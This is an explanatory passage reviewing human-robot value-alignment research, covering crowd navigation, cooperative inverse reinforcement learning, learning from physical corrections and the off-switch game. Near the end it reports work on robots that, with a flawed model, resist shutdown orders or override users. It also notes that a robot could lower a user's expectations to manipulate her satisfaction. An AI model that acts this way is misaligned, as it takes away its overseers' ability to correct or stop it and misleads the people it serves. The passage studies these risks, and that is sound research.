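A robot's policy can also fail when people react differently from those it trained with. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) measured how badly policies fail in this situation. Their simulated crowds were as large and dense as Yao and colleagues', but people either made room for the robot or avoided only one another. Three of the four robots in the table also build on Yao and colleagues' navigation method. The fourth uses BRNE, a planner Trautman helped develop, which is built on the assumption that people will help avoid collisions.

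| Robot | Success when people ignore it | Success when people react | Travel time when people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with people who ignore it | 97.20% | 100.00% | 16.2 s |
| Trained with people who react | 59.52% | 99.20% | 10.7 s |
| BRNE | 23.04% | 86.80% | 18.3 s |
| Adjusts to each crowd | 95.52% | 99.28% | 11.0 s |

The robot that trained with people who make room was fast among them, but it collided in 40 per cent of runs when nobody made room, and BRNE collided in 76 per cent. Wrongly assuming that people would ignore the robot was much safer, because it added only about five and a half seconds to each trip. This is a good argument for the drone's assumption, at least in a crowd sparse enough that the robot doesn't freeze.

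The robot in the last row is designed to avoid both mistakes. A neural network uses each person's recent movements to estimate whether they are reacting to the robot. The robot averages these estimates into a number between 0 and 1, giving the most weight to people who are close and in front of it. When the number is 0, it drives like the cautious robot in the first row, and when the number is 1, it applies everything it learned from crowds that make room.

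Santjoko and colleagues give a reason for estimating people's reactions directly instead of widening the margins whenever a forecast fails. A person who steps aside departs from the path the robot predicted but leaves the robot more space. A robot that tracks only model confidence might lower β and back away from someone who had just made room for it.

The network had the same circular problem as the safety margins, because the robot's new driving led to situations missing from the network's training data. The researchers repeatedly ran the adaptive robot, labelled the new situations and retrained the network on all the data. This raised its average accuracy from 77 to 85 per cent. The labels came from the simulator, which records who is reacting, but no such record exists for real pedestrians. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, the network reached 73 per cent on a measure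 where guessing scores 50. When the researchers tested the adaptive driving on a real robot, they specified who would react instead of using the network to infer it.

The cautious robot still had the highest average success rate across all five types of simulated crowd, at 98.35 per cent compared with 96.05 for the adaptive robot. The adaptive robot was faster, mostly because people got out of its way. It would probably classify the woman in the hallway as someone who reacts to robots, and so drive more assertively around her, without estimating whether she minds.

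## When the robot is meant to share the person's objective

A household robot, unlike one that only has to avoid people, has to know what its user wants. A simple design is to infer her objective by IRL and give it to the robot as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this design. The smaller one is that a robot that watched her get coffee every morning would learn that coffee is valuable and might start getting it for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot one permanent objective, that she gets what she wants, and letting it learn what that is.

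The larger fault is that IRL assumes she does each task efficiently, as if she were alone. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would also show it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

### A game with one objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' answer is CIRL, a game in which the person and the robot both act and receive the same score, but only the person knows what earns points. The table lists the parts of the game, using a kitchen with two recipes as an example.

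| Part | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | What is chopped, sliced or cooked so far |
| Actions | A_H, A_R | What she can do and what the robot can do |
| Transitions | T | How the food changes after both have acted |
| Possible objectives | Θ | Soup or salad |
| Reward | R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | 1 point if they finish the dish she wants |
| Starting probabilities | P₀ | The state of the kitchen at the start, and the odds of soup and salad |
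| Discount factor | γ | How much a point loses in value if it comes later |

At the start she learns θ, which stays the same throughout, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. On every turn, both see the state of the kitchen, act, and see what the other did.

She has a reason to teach because a robot that knows the recipe will earn her more points. The robot has a reason to learn because her points are also its own, so both have these reasons even though no rule requires her to teach or the robot to learn.

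Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how valuable teaching can be with an example about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ points to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, for 1.02 points, instead of one of each, for 1 point. But a robot that expects her to ignore it would take the two staples as a sign that she clearly prefers them, and would make 90 more, worth 45.9 points to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. She therefore loses 0.02 points on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone ignoring the robot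 would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The researchers also simulated people who steered a robot across a grid to show it which areas were valuable. In their example, a person who went straight to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot where that spot was and little else. A path that also visited another good area taught it much more about which areas were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen objectives, the instructive paths led to significantly better results than the efficient ones. They worked best when the robot expected its teacher to be fairly consistent but not perfect. A robot that expects random movement learns nothing from a path, while one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many objectives that would produce the same path.

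The best possible pair of strategies requires the person and the robot to coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality", since no engineer can program the person.

### Reading an action as a message

In their 2017 paper, Fisac and colleagues replace this prior agreement with a model of how people teach, taken from cognitive science. The person chooses her actions as follows:

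P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, but Q now also depends on b, the robot's current belief about θ. Q measures the best result the team can expect after her action a_H and the robot's action a_R. Her action can therefore score well because it gets the cooking done or because it corrects the robot's belief. Fisac and colleagues call a person who chooses this way *pedagogic*. They call a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions assuming she chose them this way.

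The calculation is circular because how much the robot learns from an action depends on how it interprets that action, and the right interpretation depends on when the person would choose it. Fisac and colleagues look for choices and interpretations that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the last turn to the first. They assume that the person can tell roughly what the robot believes, and treat her mistakes about this as part of the randomness in her choices.

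The main example is a kitchen in which the user wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need toasted bread, but soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. The user and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The user waits on the second turn.

When the person waits, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because she would have added spinach if she wanted salad. Standard IRL assumes she acts as though the robot already knew the recipe. She could then leave the spinach to the robot if she wanted salad, so her waiting is only weak evidence that she wants soup. Suppose the robot initially puts the probability of soup at 20 per cent, and standard IRL predicts that she would wait 60 per cent of the time if she wanted soup and 50 per cent if she wanted salad. Her waiting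 raises the probability of soup to 23 per cent. If a pragmatic robot instead predicts 90 and 5 per cent, the probability rises to 82 per cent. In the paper's example, she takes the same actions with both robots, but only the pragmatic one finishes the soup.

A person may also pause to show the robot what she wants. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a kitchen where the user wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. She adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes her turn, but adding bread or meat might confuse the robot because both ingredients fit either recipe.

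More than one set of meanings can work in the same situation. Fisac and colleagues imagine a user with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Matching the colors seems natural, but the reverse works equally well if the user and the robot both expect it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, and the researchers think robots will need to do the same. If the user and the robot settle on different conventions, the robot will fetch the wrong object every time.

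### Results with simulated cooks

Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the team would cook the right dish if the robot started by assigning equal probability to each of four recipes.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| CIRL | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

All the people in this table are simulated, and the one in the CIRL row follows the same model that the robot uses to interpret her. The 97 per cent is therefore what a team can achieve if the robot is right about how its user chooses, but real users may choose quite differently.

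Both methods do poorly when β is 1. A correct dish is worth only 1 point, so an action that guarantees success is less than three times as likely as one that guarantees failure, compared with about 148 times when β is 5. A person with a β of 1 makes so many poor choices that the robot can infer little about the recipe from her actions, and she may spoil the dish herself.

The two rows differ both in how the person behaves and in how the robot interprets her, so they don't show which matters more. Malik and colleagues varied only the person's behaviour, in a task with three ingredients and four recipes. Their robots, trained for CIRL, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with simulated people who taught them. When the simulated people acted as if the robot had nothing to learn, the success rate fell to about 70 per cent if they were perfectly rational and about 40 per cent if they were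 not.

Malik and colleagues could run such tests because they had found a faster way to solve the game. Earlier methods considered every way the person might match actions to recipes, and with three actions and four recipes there are already 81 ways. Because the person knows which recipe she wants, Malik and colleagues instead calculate her response directly from the robot's plan. For a small kitchen with three recipes, this cut the calculation time from more than six minutes to about a tenth of a second.

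Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people, which they describe as very preliminary. It gave some encouraging signs that people do teach a robot when they work with it.

### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can make serious mistakes about someone who is just going about her day. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that doesn't know whether walking on the grass is allowed and watches a person choose between the grass and the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking takes it half the time, while someone who is teaching always takes it, to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

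Suppose the robot starts from even odds of a ban on walking on the grass and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that she is just walking, raises the probability of a ban to 67 per cent. A pragmatic robot, which assumes that she is teaching, becomes certain of the ban, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. The literal robot learns too little if she was teaching, while the pragmatic robot may become certain of a rule that doesn't exist if she was just walking.

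Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of mismatch is never better than the first in any game where both players share a score. H₀ is a person who simply acts and H₁ is one who teaches. R₀ is the literal robot and R₁ the pragmatic one. U is the score they achieve together:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has three steps. First, R₁ is the best partner for a teacher, so replacing it with R₀ cannot raise the score. Second, the teacher has adapted her behaviour to R₀, so she scores at least as high with it as someone who hasn't. Third, R₀ is the best partner for a person who simply acts, so replacing it with R₁ cannot raise that person's score.

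The literal robot's worst score is therefore at least as high as the pragmatic robot's worst. But which robot to build also depends on how many points each wrong choice loses. Suppose the four scores, in the order above, are 100, 70, 60 and 55. The literal robot scores 30 points less than the pragmatic one with a user who teaches, and only 5 points more with a user who doesn't. The pragmatic robot would then do better on average if more than one user in seven taught.

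The stronger case for the literal robot comes from data on real people. Milli and Dragan used recordings from an earlier experiment in which 60 online participants moved around a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible objectives. Half of the conditions asked participants to teach. In these, participants knew that a learner would watch their moves and that the learner's points would be added to their own. In the other conditions, they played only for their own score.

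As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, though the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did in simulations.

One reason is that not everyone who sets out to teach does it as the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the participants in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead, so the mix explains only part of the result. The real participants must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers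 did not identify.

Giving the robot a model that predicted the participants better did not help either. Milli and Dragan use a small numerical example, adapted here to people crossing a park, to explain how better predictions can lead to worse inferences. Suppose three people are going to a café and six to a library. Two of the café visitors take the left path and one takes the middle. Two of the library visitors take the middle path and four take the right. One model correctly predicts that a third of library visitors take the middle path, and another wrongly predicts two thirds.

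A robot that starts from even odds sees someone on the middle path. With the accurate model, it gives the library a probability of 50 per cent. With the inaccurate one, it gives 67 per cent, which is correct because two of the three people on that path were going to the library. The inaccurate model's error offsets the robot's mistaken assumption that the café is as popular as the library. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would also have given 67 per cent.

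Most walking is probably closer to "just playing" than to teaching. A woman crossing her kitchen may be thinking about dinner, and if she pauses at the door, she may only have forgotten what she came for. Expecting its user to teach would also have made things worse for the robot that blocked the hallway. That robot became 89 per cent sure that its user hardly minded the detour. If it had assumed that a user who did mind would try to show it by refusing the detour, and so would take it only 1 per cent of the time instead of 5, it would have been 97 per cent sure.

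A literal robot can also read too much into a habit. Suppose the woman by the lawn takes the pavement nine times in ten even where walking on the grass is allowed. Five walks on the pavement should raise the probability of a ban from 50 to only 63 per cent. The literal robot raises it to 97 per cent because it assumes she would use the grass half the time if allowed.

### Robots that explain themselves

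Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to build robots that are easy to teach than robots that expect skilled teachers. Yuan, Gao and colleagues tested one way of doing this with human participants in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022). In their browser game, a student directed three simulated robot scouts across an unknown map. The team had four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The researchers gave each student a set of weights for these goals, and the scouts had to infer the weights.

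In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the student accepted or rejected it. The scouts assumed that the student chose answers to teach them. They compared the student's answers with the other seven possible combinations of yes and no, and adjusted their weights to fit what the choice suggested. One group of students saw only the proposed routes. A second group also saw a sentence about each route's benefits, and a third was told about the benefits, the drawbacks and the scouts' current weights. Yuan and colleagues analysed 45 students in each group.

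The study measured how closely the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the student's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The scouts scored 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, this means they put 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs of goals in the right order. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. All the scouts learned the same way, so the improvement must have come from the students, who gave more useful answers when they knew what the scouts were trying to do.

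The students also estimated the scouts' weights as the game went on. Those who saw only routes got no better at this, and those with full explanations did best. But the explanations made no significant difference to how much the students trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination.

This is better evidence than the simulated kitchens provide, but it concerns a simpler problem. The researchers assigned the students' weights, and the students expressed them by pressing buttons, so the scouts never had to infer anyone's own preferences from movement. The researchers also excluded 13 students as outliers, which may make the groups look more consistent than they were. Since all the scouts expected teaching, the experiment can't show whether literal scouts would have learned as well.

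Like CIRL, the game has a single correct objective, which the robots are meant to adopt. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) studies a case in which the person and the robot each have their own objective, and compares what happens when the robot adopts the person's objective and when it doesn't. It also points out that matching objectives is not enough when the person and the robot do separate tasks.

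### When she is wrong about what the robot can do

A user can teach carefully and still mislead the robot if she is wrong about what it can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, describe someone who asks a robot for a cup of tea. She wants it made with good tea leaves but doesn't say so. She does tell the robot to fetch a ladder, climb up to the cupboard, take down the good leaves and brew the tea, but she doesn't know that it can't climb ladders. If it ignored her instructions, it would use the poor leaves closest to it.

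The robot can't follow her plan, but it can work out what she expected the plan to achieve. It simulates the plan in a world where robots can climb, and lists everything that is true at the end: the tea is ready, the leaves are good, and the robot has used a ladder. Her real goal must be on this list, but some items may only be side effects. If the robot can achieve everything on the list in its own way, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks her about individual items, such as whether she needs it to use the ladder.

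The robot asks first about the items whose answers are likely to be most useful. To estimate how likely an item is to be part of her goal, it uses an exponential formula like the Boltzmann model. Her plan would be needlessly long if she only wanted tea, but the ladder would make sense if she wanted tea made with good leaves. The robot stops asking once it has a plan that covers everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about, or if she confirms something it cannot do. In the tea example, it asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than 8.

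Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, such as delivering packages and stacking blocks. They removed one part of each goal and gave the simulated user false beliefs by randomly deleting some of the conditions that actions require or undo. The robot found a suitable plan without asking anything in 13 problems. In the hardest problem, it asked an average of about 29 of 55 possible questions. It saved few questions in the block-stacking problems, where there was little to ask about.

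No people took part, and the simulated user always answered correctly. The method also assumes the robot knows exactly what its user wrongly believes about it, which may be as hard to learn as her goal.

The same problem can arise when a user shows a wheeled robot the way to the laundry room by walking up the stairs. A robot that copies her path will get stuck at the first step, and one that infers her preferences from the path may conclude that she likes stairs. With Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the robot would note where she ended up, ask whether the stairs matter, and take the lift if they don't.

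### When she changes her mind

CIRL keeps θ fixed for the whole game, but a user may start making a salad and then decide she would rather have soup. Suppose each of her first five actions is four times as likely if she wants salad as if she wants soup. A robot that starts from even odds is then 99.9 per cent sure she wants salad. If she changes her mind and each of her next actions is four times as likely if she wants soup, the robot needs five of them to return to even odds and a sixth to favour soup.

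The robot can recover faster if it allows for a 5 per cent chance, before each action, that she has switched recipes. It is then 98 per cent sure of salad after the first five actions, and favours soup two actions after she switches. The drone used much the same adjustment for β. This adjustment works when she changes her mind between recipes the robot knows, but it also makes the robot quicker to abandon the right recipe when she does something odd.

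Changes that the robot itself causes are harder to deal with, and Tsoi and colleagues address them in a 2026 paper. They propose that a robot should continually estimate its user's state of mind, including her trust, comfort and expectations, and predict how its actions will change it. The robot then tries to score well on both the task and her satisfaction, which are measured separately. If her trust were falling, for example, the robot might work more slowly for a while to regain it.

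The researchers propose this for future work and have not yet built such a robot. The proposal also does not cover a full change of objective, because their formula fixes the rule that turns the state of the task and her state of mind into the two scores. Only her state of mind changes. They leave models of how people's values drift to future work, and their experiment with the four-legged robot did not test for this drift.

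Tsoi and colleagues recognise that a robot able to improve its user's state of mind could also manipulate her. They assume that her satisfaction depends on how results compare with her expectations. Suppose it equals the quality of the robot's work minus the quality she expected. If the work is worth 6 and she expected 8, her satisfaction is −2. The robot could raise it to +2 by improving its work to 10 or by lowering her expectation to 4, and lowering her expectation may be much easier. Tsoi and colleagues argue that modelling this influence explicitly at least lets engineers limit it, for example by capping how quickly a robot may change someone's trust.

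## Corrections the robot cannot explain

In the kitchen games, the user always wanted a recipe that the robot knew. At home, a user may care about something her robot cannot represent, and when the robot makes a mistake, she may grab its arm and push. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied what a robot should learn from such a push.

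### A push to keep the cup upright

In one example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee at a slant and a person pushes the arm to bring the mug upright. The robot's objective has only one feature, the mug's distance from the table, and θ is the penalty for that distance. No value of θ can express that the mug should stay upright.

The usual way to learn from a push is to compare the robot's path before and after it. The robot takes its planned path, bends it in the direction of the push, and updates θ as follows:

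new θ = old θ − α · (features after the push − features before it)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. If a push brings the mug closer to the table, the robot infers that the person wants it there and raises the penalty for distance from the table.

Suppose the path has 20 points, θ starts at 0 and α is 0.5. Turning the mug upright also happens to lower the arm by 2 centimetres at each point, which reduces the sum of the distances by 0.4 metres. The robot raises θ to 0.2 and plans a lower path. The mug is still slanted, so the person pushes again. If this push happens to lift the arm, θ falls back. In the researchers' example, the arm's path wavered up and down while the robot learned and unlearned a preference the person never had.

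### Wasted effort as a clue

Bobu and colleagues estimate β, the robot's model confidence, from how much effort the person seems to have wasted. They assume she first decides how the features should change and then looks for an easy way to change them. If she only wanted the mug lower, she would push straight down, so if her push goes mostly sideways or twists the arm, she probably wanted something else.

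The robot therefore looks for the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount as her actual push, u. It then estimates β from the difference in effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

β̂ is the estimate of β, ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push, λ sets how heavily effort is penalized, and k is the number of directions in which a push can vary. The formula comes from the Boltzmann model. Pushes that change the known features equally get the same score from θ, so θ cancels and only effort is left. The logarithm of the push's probability is then, apart from a constant, (k/2) · log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²), and β̂ is the value of β that maximizes it.

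For example, let pushes vary in two directions, down and sideways, so that k is 2, and let λ be 1. Both pushes in the table have a downward strength of 3, so they lower the mug equally. Their sideways strengths are 0.5 and 4.

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u\*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight down | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Mostly sideways | 25 | 9 | 0.06 |

These numbers mean little until the robot knows what β̂ usually looks like. The researchers therefore recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. From these recordings the robot can work out the probability, p, that a new push is explained, and it multiplies the update by p:

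new θ = old θ − α · p · (features after the push − features before it)

If a β̂ of 0.06 is 19 times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, a robot that starts from even odds sets p to 5 per cent. The sideways push then raises θ by 0.01 instead of 0.2. The full rule also adjusts p for how well the new path fits the objective. The rule matches the usual update when p is 1, and the robot learns nothing when p is 0.

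People often change several features by accident, so the robot makes this calculation separately for each one.

### Twelve people carrying coffee past a laptop

The researchers also applied β to complete demonstrations. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's objective had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights for these features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. It updated its belief about each pairing of weights and β, much as the drone did with its walker.

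When people tried to protect the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. Two people came too close to the laptop, and with all 12 demonstrations combined, the weights were still right but the most probable β fell from 100 to about 1. When people tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every combination of weights.

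The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some of the paths that kept the coffee away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest route around their bodies, which passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. The robot could detect that it was missing a feature only when someone's path happened to avoid the person but not the laptop.

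A low β can also be a false alarm. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot already had a feature for the cup's distance from the table. By the robot's formula, the best path drops to table height at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot was therefore unsure after a single demonstration, although it inferred the right answer from all 12 together.

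### What the user study found

To calibrate the method for pushes, the researchers recorded single corrections from another 12 people. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting. Pushes without a matching feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned false preferences from them.

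They then ran a user study with 12 new participants, ten of whom had a technical background. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant corrected both a robot that always learned fully and one that estimated β, and was not told how either worked.

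When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up with paths significantly closer to the correct one (p = 0.001), and its weights wandered significantly less. When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly. The researchers take this to mean that estimating β does no harm, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a small loss.

Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, though they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because the method stops the robot from learning something false about the table but does not teach it anything about the angle of the cup.

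The researchers told participants what to want and showed them the correct path beforehand. This gave the researchers a true objective to measure against, but it meant the study did not test corrections based on people's own preferences.

### Why more features can hide the problem

A feature for tilt would have let the robot interpret the push correctly. But Bobu and colleagues warn that adding features also enriches the robot's hypothesis space, and a robot with a rich hypothesis space can find some explanation for almost any single push. It then treats the small remaining mismatch as ordinary human noise and never detects that the true explanation is missing.

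Suppose each feature has a 10 per cent chance of fitting an unrelated push by coincidence. With three features, the chance that at least one fits is 27 per cent. With 30 features, it is 96 per cent, and counting combinations of features would raise it further.

More pushes in different situations would help, because the same wrong feature would have to fit all of them. With 30 features, the chance that one of them fits two unrelated pushes is 26 per cent, and for three pushes it is 3 per cent. The researchers therefore recommend collecting plenty of varied input, though users may have to keep correcting the robot after they feel they have been clear.

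They also acknowledge that a low β cannot show whether the robot is missing an objective or has the wrong model of how people push. For example, someone with a stiff shoulder may push sideways because pushing down hurts.

### Ignore, comply, stop or ask

A robot that cannot explain a push still has to decide what to do next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot helping someone at close quarters may dismiss the correction and carry on with its task. They suggest that a robot collaborating with a person stop and ask for clarification if β is below a threshold, which engineers choose, for every θ.

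Dismissing the push protects the learned objective, which is useful if the person only bumped into the arm. But if she was trying to keep her coffee from spilling, the arm gives way while she pushes and then returns to its planned path, with the mug still at a slant. Pushing harder will not help, because a harder sideways push lowers β̂ further.

The robot could instead comply without learning. It would hold the mug at the angle she left it for the rest of the trip and leave θ unchanged. This respects her correction without inferring a false reason for it, but the robot will make the same mistake tomorrow. It also has to guess how long the correction applies, since she may have wanted the new angle only while the mug passed over the laptop.

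Stopping requires the least understanding and is often safe for a slow arm above a table. It is less safe when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil or helping someone out of a chair. Of the four responses, only asking might correct the robot's objective, but the robot has to know what to ask about.

### When it pays to defer

A robot could also treat the push as an order and obey it because its user probably knows better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this idea in their 2016 paper *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to allow the plan or switch the robot off. The plan is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as the robot's best decision on its own:

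E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 points to her and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth minus 20. Acting alone is worth 4 points on average. Waiting is worth 8, because she allows the good plan and blocks the bad one.

The robot gains from waiting because it is unsure what she wants and expects to learn this from her decision. If she decides wrongly one time in three, waiting is worth only 4 points, the same as acting alone. If she makes mistakes more often, the robot calculates that it will do better by not giving her the choice.

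*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. Suppose a user chooses each morning whether her robot carries her mug quickly or slowly, and one time in five she picks the option she likes less. An obedient robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If her preference never changes, a robot that follows the majority of three earlier orders is right about 90 per cent of the time.

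Now suppose that she prefers care when the mug is full, which is one morning in four, and speed when it is half empty, but the robot has no feature for how full it is. Because she usually asks for speed, the robot will eventually carry every mug quickly. It will then be right 75 per cent of the time, which is worse than simply obeying her, and all its mistakes will involve full mugs. Milli and colleagues also studied robots with missing features, and concluded that robots might sensibly disobey some orders but should err on the side of obedience.

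Ryan Carey's 2017 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* applies the same objection to shutdown orders. Under CIRL, a robot has a reason to obey such an order only if it can learn something from the order about what is valuable. Carey constructed cases in which a mistake in the robot's model of the objective removes that reason.

The slanted mug illustrates his point. If the robot has no feature for tilt, it may be certain that its plan is worth 10 points. If it estimates that she decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9 points, so the robot has a reason to keep going. When she tries to stop it, the robot can only interpret her order as a mistake, even though her order is most informative when the robot's model can't represent the reason for it.

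Estimating β does not solve this by itself. In the Boltzmann formula, a β of 0 means that her actions have nothing to do with what she wants, and a robot has no reason to defer to random behaviour. So the robot needs a separate rule to stop when its confidence is low, such as the threshold that Bobu and colleagues propose. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works correctly, even if the rest of the robot's model is wrong. A simple example is an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors. It stops the arm whatever the value of θ, but the robot doesn't learn from it what was wrong with the mug.

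### Asking for a better demonstration

Two studies from 2026 try to make robots ask about the right thing. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out that people teaching a robot can't attend to everything at once. Someone concentrating on keeping a mug upright may move it past a laptop at a distance of 20 centimetres in one demonstration and 60 in the next. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care how close the mug gets to the laptop or was too focused on keeping it upright to notice.

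The researchers give each feature its own β to represent how closely the teacher attended to it. If the β for the laptop is close to 0, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever weight she gives the laptop, so they contain no evidence about that weight. To identify such features, the robot compares how much each one varies between the demonstrations with how much it varies between simulated demonstrations by people who did or didn't attend to it. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives the named feature a high β and the others a low one.

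In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, the robot either asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the feature. The researchers scored the learned objective by the quality of the paths it selected, on a scale from the worst available path to the best. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked without explanation and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

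The differences were significant, but the gain was only about 2 per cent of the scale and came largely from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, the score after an explanation fell by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three groups, the groups no longer differed significantly.

When the robot's explanation named the feature it needed help with, most people reported concentrating on that feature, and their demonstrations varied more in the others. When the robot showed its behaviour instead, people often misidentified the feature. But naming the feature did not significantly change their workload, and as many participants preferred watching the robot's attempt as preferred the explanation. One said it was easier to make a small change to a path they could see.

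### Asking which path is better

A person who struggled to demonstrate something may not do much better when asked to try again. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot therefore shows the person two paths and asks which one they prefer.

The robot chooses its questions using what it learned from the flawed demonstrations, so if it has wrongly concluded that she doesn't mind mugs passing close to her, it will waste its first questions undoing that mistake. The researchers' robot instead keeps its estimates for the features she taught well, discards those for the features she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks about the pair of paths it expects to learn the most from, usually a pair that differs in the neglected feature. It can also tell her which feature to focus on.

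In simulation, this gave scores 13 per cent higher than standard questioning after five questions and 11 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain, 31 per cent after four questions, came when a robot carrying a utensil near a stove had to learn both how close it could come to a person and where it could point the utensil.

In the user study, another 12 people each answered ten questions per task with each of four versions of the robot. One version corrected its starting estimates, one explained its questions, one did both and one did neither. Correcting the estimates and explaining the questions each significantly improved what the robot learned, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's workload. But participants did not feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to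 learn, and they did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations.

One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. A related problem appeared in the simulations when only one feature needed attention. Explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the scores fell. The robot learned from the answers what the person thought about that feature in isolation, but not how she would trade it off against the rest.

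The researchers compared these participants with the 12 who had given demonstrations after an explanation in the earlier study. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations (3.8 out of 100 compared with 31.7), which is unsurprising because the paths appeared in a simulation and participants did not have to move an arm. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

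In both user studies, the robot's task was easier than it would be in a home, because the researchers told it which feature it had failed to learn. In the second study's simulations, the robot had to work this out itself, and it sometimes discarded a correct estimate.

More importantly for the slanted mug example, both methods assume the robot's list already includes every feature that matters. They let the robot ask about a known feature that someone taught badly. The robot in that 2020 example had no feature for tilt, so it could only have asked an open question, such as "What did I do wrong?", and would then have needed a way to turn the answer into a new feature.

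### The moments before a correction

A robot can also learn from when a person steps in. If a user lets the robot carry the mug for three seconds and then grabs its arm, they probably found the first three seconds acceptable, or at least better than what the robot was about to do.

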